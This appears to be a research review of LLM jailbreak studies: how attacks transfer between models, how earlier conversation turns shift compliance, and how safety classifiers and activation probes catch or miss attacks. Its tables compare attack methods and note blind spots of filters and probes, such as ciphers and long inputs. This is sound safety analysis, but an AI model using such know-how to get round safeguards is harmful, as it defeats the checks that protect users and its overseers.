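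This is good evidence that making a model more like its target increases transfer, but weaker evidence that the measured similarity is the cause, because imitation also changes a model's style, wording and probably much else. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They also trained each of the three pairs only once, with one configuration.

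*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), the version Angell and colleagues published at the ICLR conference, adds a comparison between types of attack. Persona attacks, which have the model play a character, transferred far more often than attacks that encode the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this to mean that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

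### Why text attacks transfer and image attacks mostly don't

Earlier studies disagreed about how well attacks transfer between models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG, the automated search for character strings, to develop attacks on open models, and some also worked on commercial ones. Results were less consistent by 2024, and Angell and colleagues cite work from that year as evidence that transfer is unreliable, especially to heavily safety-trained models. Two groups, Schaeffer and colleagues and Rando and colleagues, also tried to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In these attacks, an algorithm adjusts an image's pixels until the model complies. Both groups found almost no transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues found this even with an image developed on eight models at once.

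*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. All language models take text as input, and models with similar training respond to it in similar ways. An attack on a model's internal activations relies on how that model arranges them, and two models can give the same answers while arranging their activations quite differently.

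They illustrate this with a simple network whose output is *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its internal representation of the input *x* and *w* is a list of weights. A second network represents every input as *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and uses the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input affects them equally. But adding the same disturbance *δ* to both representations changes the first network's output by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *w* · (*Qδ*), which is usually different.

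If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the best possible disturbance for the first network has an average effect of zero on the second, and it pushes the output the wrong way half the time. The typical size of its effect, as a share of its effect on the first network, is about

√(2 / (π*H*))

For *H* = 4,096, the width of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this is about 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the calculation illustrates the idea but doesn't predict actual transfer rates.

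Their experiments follow the same pattern. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Disturbances to the pixels transferred between the classifiers, while disturbances to the internal layers mostly didn't. They then attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of words. These sometimes worked on the model they were developed on but rarely on others. The soft prompts varied a lot in strength from one run to the next, which weakens this part of the evidence.

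Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model much like a soft prompt. In the models they studied, an encoder turns the image into numbers and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Each model learns its own projector, so an image tuned to one projector takes on a different meaning when it passes through another. Text doesn't pass through the projector, but the success of text attacks still varied between models. Gupta and colleagues developed each text attack on two of 16 vision-language models and tested it on the other 14. A single attack worked on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests, depending on the model.

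Gupta and colleagues also restored transfer by choosing models with similar internals. They saved 13 versions of one Llama model at different stages of training on three datasets, and soft prompts transferred well between them. The average cosine similarity between the versions' activations, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 between independently developed models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which proposes the same theory, calls this similarity the deciding mechanism. Gupta and colleagues describe it as one sufficient condition, possibly among others, and their experiments support only this weaker claim.

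Text attacks transfer here without aligned activations, which is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that similar representations predict transfer, because the two groups measured different things. The neighbour measure depends only on which prompts lie close together, so rotating all of a model's activations leaves it unchanged. The same rotation would defeat an attack on the activations. Two models could therefore be perfectly similar by the neighbour measure and vulnerable to many of the same text jailbreaks, but to none of the same soft prompts.

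### Transfer rates, strong models and weak models

Xu and colleagues measured transfer rates by developing prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then sending them to three open-weight models: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The ratio in the table is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source, averaged over the source-target pairs. The direct rate comes from the earlier test, which ran each method from scratch on ten models that did not include these three targets.

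| Attack | Approach | Direct success (%) | Transfer success (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Search for an agreeing opening | 58 | 43 | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasive arguments | 49 | 36 | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Request inside an ordinary task | 67 | 32 | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Several turns | 61 | 31 | 0.62 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Prompts written by a second model | 40 | 30 | 0.65 |
| PAIR | Prompts written by a second model | 50 | 28 | 1.34 |
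| Flip | Reordered text | 42 | 23 | 1.32 |
| MultiJail | Translation | 30 | 19 | 0.95 |
| CodeAttacker | Request presented as code | 55 | 18 | 0.42 |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 26 | 11 | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Variations on written templates | 52 | 8 | 0.31 |
| BON | Many small random edits | 18 | 4 | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Cipher | 27 | 4 | 0.14 |

Even the best attack transfers less than half the time. An attack's direct success is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. GPTFuzzer works about as often as PAIR when run afresh, but its prompts transfer much less often. The cipher scores lowest on both transfer measures, consistent with Angell and colleagues' finding.

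PAIR, Flip and DrAttack have ratios above 1, so on average their prompts did better on the target than on the source. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source is the stronger model. A prompt developed against strong safeguards may still fail against them but easily get past weaker ones. They infer that weaker models face more risk once attackers can use advanced models to develop prompts.

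Attacks may well transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones, but the average ratio exaggerates the effect because a very low success rate on one source can inflate it. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its prompts had transferred at the average rate of 11.42% from every source, the ratio would be 4.6 for Claude and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the other three. The average would be about 1.5, even though the prompts did worse on the targets than on three of the four sources. A high ratio also doesn't show that developing a prompt on a strong model improves it, since a less refined prompt might have worked just as often on a weak target. Testing this would require comparing prompts from strong and weak sources on the same target.

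MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, succeeded on 35% to 68.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and three small open models, but on only 2% to 28% for the other six models. The more capable models were harder to attack this way even though they understand other languages better, probably because their safety training also carries over better to those languages. These rates combine several languages, so a model with a low rate may still be weak in one of them.

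### Which explanation fits?

Shared training data and model family explain some of the transfer. In experiments with vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues saw signs that text attacks transferred better between models built on the same language model, while sharing a vision component made little difference. But the same attack can have very different success rates within a family. LLM-Adaptive worked on 96% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and on none to Qwen2.5-Max, and ReNeLLM worked on 82% and 0%. Xu and colleagues reached Qwen2.5-Max through an API, so a provider's filter may have contributed to the zeros. The distillation experiments also increased transfer between families, so transfer can improve even when two models don't have the same original training data.

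The distillation experiments are evidence that transfer doesn't require two models to have learned the same refusals. The student never saw the teacher refuse or answer a harmful request, yet attacks transferred better after distillation. Safety training can still matter, since one of the methods that Mao and colleagues tried on the Qwen3 models made PAIR less successful and GCG more successful.

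*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026) connects transfer between models to the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that largely controls whether a model refuses. The study examined suffixes, text that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Transfer correlated strongly with how much the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix, how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction, and how far it moves them in other directions. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered little. Because the first property belongs to the request alone, an attack may seem to transfer partly because models refuse that request only weakly to begin with.

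Lin et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute the limited transfer of optimised attack sequences to overfitting, meaning that the sequences depend on the exact parameters of the source model. This is a good explanation for an attack like GCG, which uses one model's internals to search for its string. It can't explain why CipherChat transfers so badly, because that method uses no feedback from the source model and so can't overfit to it.

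For ciphers, capability is a more likely explanation, because a model has to decode a request before it can give a harmful answer, and the targets in the transfer test were fairly small. But the attack also depends on the model not having learned to refuse requests in that cipher, as mismatched generalisation would predict. CipherChat succeeded on 68% of requests to Mistral-7B, a small model, but on only 0.5% of requests to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

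The usual success rates don't show whether a model refused a request or misread it, because a judge who scores how helpful an answer is will give both a low score. A tester could tell them apart by sending harmless questions in the same cipher. If the model can't answer those either, its failure to give harmful help is no evidence of how well its safety training works, and a more capable successor may turn out to be vulnerable.

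Shared representations best explain why attacks in ordinary language transfer between models, and overfitting explains why many optimised strings don't. Whether a cipher attack works depends on both the model's capability and its safety training. This evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, and Angell and colleagues tested only single messages. None of the transfer tests included safety classifiers, so their results apply to models, not to deployed systems.

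### Using transfer for defence

If jailbreaks developed for a large model also work on a small one, a defender can try each prompt on the small model first. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard built on this idea. A classifier that reads only the prompt takes little compute but misses many attacks. LlamaGuard 2, used this way, detected 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts written for Llama-3-70B. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but the large model must first write that answer. In the paper's design, a very small "draft" model quickly writes several answers, and an existing classifier reads them together with the prompt. If the classifier labels the prompt unsafe, the large model never receives it.

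The draft model doesn't need to be safe or particularly good. It is more useful if it is easy to jailbreak, because its harmful drafts reveal what the prompt is meant to produce. The transfer of attacks from strong models to weak ones is a risk for whoever runs the weak model, but here it helps the defender.

Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones. They started from 50 harmful requests and used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to write 30,000 prompts against three large models. They then sent the prompts to six small models with between 125 million and one billion parameters and collected up to 35 answers per prompt. Transfer rates varied, but the share of unsafe answers was distributed differently for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts. A classifier can use that difference to detect jailbreaks, even when most of the answers to a given jailbreak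 are harmless.

The safeguard reduced the rate of missed GCG and AutoDAN attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with LlamaGuard 2 reading only the prompt. Compared with LlamaGuard 2 reading the large model's answer as well, it reduced the rate by 17.38% and cut the time to a response by 97% for Llama-3-70B. It correctly classified 98% of harmless prompts, as did both alternatives, and delayed responses to them by only 0.59%.

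The improvements varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 32.92% for the first comparison and 44.65% for the second. The average reduction in the second comparison was 17.38%, and no reduction can exceed 100%, so a spread that wide almost certainly means that in some settings the safeguard missed more attacks than the classifier that read the large model's answer.

Ciphers would probably be a weak point. A draft model with a few hundred million parameters is unlikely to decode a request that a large model can decode, so its drafts would be harmless nonsense and give the classifier little useful information. The three attacks Cai and colleagues used don't test this. An attacker who knew about the draft model could also look for prompts that only the large model can interpret.

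## How do earlier turns change the answer to the same request?

Most of the transfer tests sent each model a single message. In a conversation, the reply depends on the whole conversation state, so earlier turns can make the model more or less likely to answer. If *s* is the system prompt, *q*₁ to *q*ₜ are the user's messages and *r*₁ to *r*ₜ₋₁ are the earlier replies, the model draws its next reply from

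P(*r*ₜ | *s*, *q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ)

In most of a model's training text, speakers who have just agreed to something keep cooperating and speakers who have refused keep refusing. An earlier reply is therefore evidence of what the assistant will do next, whether or not the model wrote it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites two early demonstrations. Anil and colleagues made models more compliant with hundreds of invented examples of an assistant complying, and Zeming Wei and colleagues made attacks less successful by inserting invented refusals.

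Giving the model a role, such as a security instructor, in the system prompt or a user message also changes which replies fit the text. A long context has room for more examples and puts more text between a rule and the reply it should govern. When a conversation outgrows the space available, the software may cut the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. That can remove a rule or an earlier refusal, but it can also remove the preparation that an attack depends on.

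### Who can change the history

Products differ, but the usual division is as follows.

| Part of the conversation state | User of a product | Caller of an API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually cannot change it | Writes it |
| Role for the model | Can only ask for one in a message | Can also set one in the system prompt |
| User's earlier messages | Writes them and can sometimes edit them | Can edit, add or delete them |
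| Model's earlier replies | Can discard them by starting a new chat | Can rewrite, invent or delete them |
| Long context | Can send long messages | Can also add invented exchanges |
| Truncation and summaries | Leaves them to the product's software | Can choose what to send, including a summary |

Someone using another company's app belongs in the first column even if the app runs on an API, because the app's developer makes the API calls. A test that inserts replies the model never gave therefore shows what an API caller could do. If a test uses only the model's real replies, its results may also apply to someone typing into a chat window.

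### The same request after a refusal or an acceptance

Ordinary conversation records can't show how a refusal affects later replies. Singhania and colleagues, whom Jordan cites, found in 2025 that attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations where the first reply was a refusal. But models are more likely to refuse the worst requests at the start, and those requests would probably have failed later too. A controlled test avoids this problem by keeping the final request the same and changing only the history.

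Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, ran such a test on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next 80B, using real questions from the public forum Security StackExchange. Fifty were ambiguous, because the help was dual-use or the person's authorisation was unclear. Each model received each question alone, after two invented replies that refused an earlier copy of it, and after two that accepted it. The models complied fully with 75.3% of the questions when asked alone, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances.

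Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier refusals have a stronger effect than earlier acceptances, but this may be because acceptances had less room to make a difference. When the questions were asked alone, 301 of the 400 answers already complied fully and 99 didn't. Earlier refusals reduced the number of fully compliant answers by a net 70, about 23% of the 301. Earlier acceptances increased it by a net 23, also about 23% of the 99.

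Models complied more often after an invented acceptance than after refusals, even when the acceptance concerned an unrelated request. In a smaller test with histories of matched length, they complied 42% of the time after refusals, 68% after accepting an unrelated request and 77% after accepting the same one. After refusals, they still fully answered 397 of 400 clearly harmless questions, so the history seems to matter most for requests near the edge of what a model will answer. Yang and colleagues count a block by the provider as non-compliance, so some of the differences could come from classifiers that read the whole exchange.

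Jordan instead tested real refusals, using a technique psychologists call "door in the face", in which someone asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. The smaller request was for a negative opinion about a group of institutions, such as which one best fits an allegation. The larger request was to rank the whole group, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan also tried the smaller request after a harmless factual question. The table shows the percentage of tries in which each model complied with the smaller request, over 60 such requests with ten tries each.

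| Model | Request alone | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
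| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The technique made four of Anthropic's models more likely to comply than the request alone did, and made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to comply. The changes on the other two models were small enough to be chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied about equally often with the request alone, so initial compliance doesn't explain why the technique had opposite effects on them.

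The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, perhaps because it made a factual reply seem more fitting than an accusation. Some of the drops in the last column may therefore come from having any earlier exchange at all. Compliance was higher after the larger request than after the harmless question on all nine models, though only by one to two points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

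Jordan repeated the test on six models with requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, so the effect is not a general jailbreak. Those requests mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests of this kind to ask for an explanation of the same topic, 263 were no longer refused. In these tests, the kind of output requested affected refusals far more than the earlier turns did.

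The two studies can both be right about refusals. In Yang and colleagues' study, the invented replies were refusals of the same request that followed, so refusing again was consistent. In Jordan's test, the model had refused a more extreme request. Jordan suggests that the model stays consistent with the scope of its refusal, which may allow it to answer the milder version.

### How much of the history an attack needs

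Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that truncating the conversation history lowered compliance with an unchanged final request. Inserting a refusal into the history also lowered compliance, most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening. These results show that the history was a cause of the compliance, but not how much of the history was necessary.

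Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured this directly. They took successful attacks, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies as it went. If *v*ⱼ is the judge's score at turn *j* of the original attack, and *v*ⱼ,ₖ is the score after sending only the last *k* messages up to that turn, the effective horizon is

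*H* = min { *k* : *v*ⱼ,ₖ ≥ *v*ⱼ − *ε* }

where *ε* is the largest drop in score that still counts as recovering the attack's progress. Dividing *H* by *j* gives the share of the messages that the attack needed.

For two automated attacks, this share averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 in conversations of three or more turns. In the largest test, 111 successful five-turn attacks averaged 0.51, or between two and three messages. More than half of the two-turn attacks needed only the last message. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because an attack that can lose half its history may still need the other half. They also show that these attacks didn't depend on the exact wording of the model's earlier replies, since the model wrote new ones each time.

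The effective horizon doesn't measure how many turns an attacker needs to find the attack, because the attacker may have used replies to the early messages to decide what to ask next. It also depends on the judge, and luck can make it look shorter than it is. Suppose a five-turn attack works reliably only with all five messages, but each shorter version has a 20% chance of working by luck. With one replay per length, the measured share of turns needed would average 0.67 instead of 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays could make their estimates more robust.

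### More turns or more tries?

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that retrying a single message often gains as much as a multi-turn attack. An attacker who sends five messages in one conversation has five chances to get a harmful answer and can learn from each reply. Comparing that conversation with a single attempt can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of trying again. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% with a single turn. If every request were equally difficult, five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

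A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks should vary only whether the target receives the earlier turns. The harmful requests, target model, settings and judge should be the same. Both attackers should be equally capable, get the same feedback, be able to try the same number of strategies, and send the target the same number of messages, counting retries and abandoned conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close to this by allowing multi-turn attacks five turns and giving single-turn attacks roughly the same number of calls to the target. One of the single-turn attacks, PAIR, can revise its prompt up to five times based on earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt without that history.

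The budget and the judge can even change which multi-turn attack looks strongest. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks with close to their original papers' settings, allowing up to 50 messages, and again with at most ten messages and no restarts. They then counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed. The table shows the percentage success rates on GPT-5.

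| Attack | Large budget, original judge | Small budget, original judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo, which escalates gradually, ranks last in the first column but second in the final column. Foot-in-the-door, which also builds up from small requests, loses few of its successes when the budget shrinks but most of them when all three judges have to agree. Zhang and colleagues compared only multi-turn attacks, so their results show why the controls matter but don't test the retry argument.

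Studies that directly compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks differ on how much extra turns help. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave each format one attempt at the same harmful aims, and the multi-turn conversations exposed more failures. However, a six-turn conversation counted as one attempt even though it involves six messages, and the single-turn prompts were produced by a separate method. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), where an attacker model learned to manipulate another AI agent, extra turns added little. The attacker's success rate on the hardest training tasks peaked at 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three, even though the single-message attacker settled on prompts of only about 70 tokens.

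In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), an extra turn often made jailbreaks less successful. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write either one message or two. On Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models, the one-message attacker succeeded 60% to 96% of the time and the two-message attacker only 18% to 33%. On Mistral 7B, both succeeded about 65% of the time. The gap on the other models may be due more to how the attacker was trained than to the models themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest that more turns make it harder to tell which message earned the reward, and that the attacker may start out biased towards direct requests.

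The same study gives a reason not to rely on fixed test conversations. An existing test of whether a model will disown a correct answer when the user objects found failures in at most 1.4% of cases on four of the five models tested. Attackers trained against those four models succeeded 18% to 52% of the time. Other fixed histories, such as the ones Yang and colleagues used, may also miss attacks that adapt to the model.

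The clearest evidence that conversation has a real effect comes from mental health counselling. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated client who talks to a model acting as a counsellor for up to ten turns and tries to draw it into harmful behaviour, such as encouraging dependency or making the client doubt their own experience. An automated judge scores the harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counts as a successful attack. Without multi-turn interaction, the success rate fell from 97.8% to 50.4% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 91.6% to 14.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.0% to 16.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

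Removing the extra turns also left fewer attempts, so this result alone doesn't refute the retry argument. Lee and colleagues also tested an adapted version of PAIR, which retries with single messages. It succeeded 24% to 52% of the time across eight models, compared with 91% to nearly 100% for the full method. Retrying therefore didn't match the full method's success rate, although the two methods searched for attacks differently and may have had different budgets.

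Claude Haiku 4.5 had a refusal rate of 85.9% in these tests, yet the attack success rate was 97.0%. A conversation with frequent refusals can still contain a harmful reply, and the threshold for harm was low. One example that scores 2 is a counsellor gently asking whether colleagues really meant to exclude the client. The 97.0% is therefore not comparable with, for example, a success rate for obtaining working malware.

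On this evidence, retrying probably explains much of the multi-turn advantage when a single message can contain the whole harmful request. It explains less when the harm comes from how the conversation develops, as when a counsellor gradually encourages dependency.

### Losing rules when nobody is attacking

A model may stop following rules set earlier in a conversation, including those in the system prompt, even when no one is attacking it. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested this with harmless rules, such as a word limit or an instruction to write in capitals, which simulated users added, changed and withdrew over four to eight turns. Programs checked whether each reply followed the rules. Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. It also kept following withdrawn rules on 11% of the turns after a change, counting only rules that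 a reply would rarely satisfy by chance.

The decline may not come from length alone, because later turns could also have more rules in force, up to three. The rules also came from the user and concerned formatting, whereas a model learns most of its refusals in training. The result is therefore most relevant to restrictions that exist only in the text of the conversation. If a model breaks such a restriction on the eighth turn of an attack, it may partly be because models tend to lose track of instructions as a conversation goes on. A tester could check whether the model also breaks the restriction in an equally long harmless conversation.

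Varshney and Yadav also asked the untrained model to summarize the current rules in a list before each answer. Its list was correct only 0.3% of the time, and the share of rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%. In another test, a correct list supplied from outside raised that share from 80% to 88%. But when the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed those rules 38% of the time, compared with 13% without a list. A summary can therefore bring back a rule by mentioning that it no longer applies. These tests don't show whether a summary that mentions or omits an earlier refusal has a similar effect on harmful requests.

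Training Llama 3.1 8B to keep a correct list of the rules didn't solve the problem either. The trained model listed the rules correctly on 92% of turns in familiar kinds of conversation, but followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before training. That rate fell below its original level only after further training that contrasted replies obeying withdrawn rules with correct ones. Like the reasoning models that identified a risk and answered anyway, the model had the relevant information but didn't act on it.

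### Which effects depend on the model?

Building up to a request gradually can help an attack on one model and hinder it on another. Yang and colleagues also broke 75 cybersecurity tasks into steps, starting with an explanation and ending with a limited demonstration, and then asked for another version. Overall, full compliance fell from 74.2% for the direct request to 57.2%, but it rose on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Of the responses that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The steps may have made the purpose of the request clearer to some models. This test is less controlled than the one with invented replies, because the final message also changed.

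The effect of roles also varies between models. Lee and colleagues designed their attacks to draw the counsellor into a particular role in the harm, such as starting it or going along with it. Without this targeting, the attacks' success rate fell from 91.6% to 28.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 97.8% to 85.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Agreement and refusal have more consistent effects when two histories are compared with each other than when one is compared with a fresh conversation. Invented acceptances led to more compliance than invented refusals on seven of the eight models Yang and colleagues tested. All nine models Jordan tested were more willing to answer after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. But whether a real refusal makes a model more or less willing than it would be in a fresh conversation depends on the model, and the effect differs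 even among Anthropic's models. A tester can expect the history to matter on a new model, but has to measure whether a given history makes that model more or less compliant.

The other findings may not apply as widely. Wei and colleagues measured the effective horizon of successful attacks on only two Llama models, and the turn-by-turn decline in rule-following comes from one small Llama model. Attacks on other models may need more or less of the history to work, and those models may follow their instructions for longer.

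## What do safety classifiers catch that the model does not?

A safety classifier only scores text or activations for harm and doesn't have to answer the user. Attacks such as role-play, which exploit the model's conflict between following instructions and refusing, should therefore influence it less. It can also check an answer that the model has started to write, and the developer can retrain the classifier or move its threshold without changing the model.

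### What each classifier reads

| Classifier | What it reads | When it acts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The request | Before the model answers | Harm that appears only when the model puts scattered pieces together |
| Output | The answer alone | While the model writes, or afterwards | Answers in a code that only the request explains |
| Exchange | The request and answer together | Before the answer and again as it grows | Disguises that work on both |
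| Probe | The target model's activations | While the model reads or writes | Inputs unlike its training examples, such as very long ones |

An input classifier has to predict from the request whether the answer would be harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also trained their input classifier to block requests for coded answers, because their output classifier might not be able to decode them.

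After each token the model writes, that output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. An exchange classifier does the same but also reads the request. Terms vary between papers, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses "output guard" for a classifier that reads the request and answer together.

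A probe is a small classifier trained on the target model's activations. In its simplest form, it calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations at one token, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. The target model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost.

Mao and colleagues found that reasoning models often identify a risk and answer anyway. If the model's activations also reflect the harm, a probe can flag the exchange whatever the model writes. But He and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on activations labelled DeepInception prompts harmless at every layer, so a probe can miss an attack that changes how the model represents the request.

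A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can also miss an attack in a long input. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a 100-token prompt but about −0.98 in a 10,000-token prompt, where the probe misses the attack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, address this by using the highest score instead, or the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against cyberattack misuse in Gemini, its main model.

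### What follows a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the request or stop the answer. A system can also pass the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier. In the design that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe's score settles the case when it is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. The language model handled only about 8% of cases, yet the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone. The error bars were wide, however.

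After a flag, a provider can also switch to another model, as Anthropic does on its API, or review the account. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its classifiers suggests investigating users who repeatedly trigger them and updating the classifiers if this reveals a weakness.

### How much does the classifier add?

In a system with a safety classifier, either the classifier or the model can refuse a request, and published results often add the two kinds of refusal together. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They put WildGuard, a text classifier, in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 prompts in each test. When the attack encoded the request, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the models refused 34 to 44 of the others, so the classifier produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the request appeared in an image, WildGuard blocked none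 of the prompts because it never received the image.

In the third setting, WildGuard was given the plain request behind the encoded attack, and its share rose to 99%. No deployed classifier has that information, but Zhang and colleagues found that released test software can supply it without the tester noticing. A published result may therefore credit a classifier with recognizing an encoded attack when the software had given it the plain request.

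Even when it is correct, the share of harmful prompts a classifier blocks doesn't measure what the classifier adds, because the model might have refused the same prompts. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain harmful requests meant for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 3% of them had succeeded without it. Pixtral-12B was much more compliant. Harmful requests in images succeeded on it 60% of the time with no classifier, 2% with a classifier that reads images, and about 60% with the two that read only text. Testers have to run the same attacks with and without a classifier to find out what it catches that the model doesn't.

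### Why small error rates matter

If π is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful requests that a classifier flags at its operating point, and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags (the false-positive rate), then the share of flagged requests that are really harmful is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of those. These numbers are invented, but real services also receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

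| False-positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Here, a 5% false-positive rate means blocking more than 500 harmless users for every attacker. Even at 0.05%, most flags are wrong, so a single flag is weak evidence against an account. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because a classifier that wrongly flags one question from a chemistry student will probably wrongly flag the next one too.

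Developers therefore often set the false-positive rate first. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for a later version of their system and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Two classifiers' detection rates are comparable only if their false-positive rates on the same harmless requests are similar.

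### Ten attacks against six filters

Xin and colleagues, whose definition of success appears in the first section, tested ten attack methods on seven models with six filters. They used 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Five of the filters could check both input and output, while GradSafe, which analyses a model's gradients, could check only input. The table's first two columns of figures show how often each filter flagged plain prompts, and the last two show how often two attacks on GPT-4o got past it. All figures are percentages.

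| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | CodeChameleon undetected | Crescendo undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77 | 5 | 41 | 23 |
| LlamaGuard | 96 | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| PromptGuard | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecGuard | 47 | 6 | 0 | 48 |
| GradSafe | 97 | 12 | 100 | 3 |
| o3, used as a filter | 99 | 14 | 2 | 1 |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard alone would guarantee that result, because it flagged every harmless prompt too. The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard, because o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, missed at most about 9% of attempts for any combination of attack and model. But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, took about seven seconds per check and cost $9,600 per million requests.

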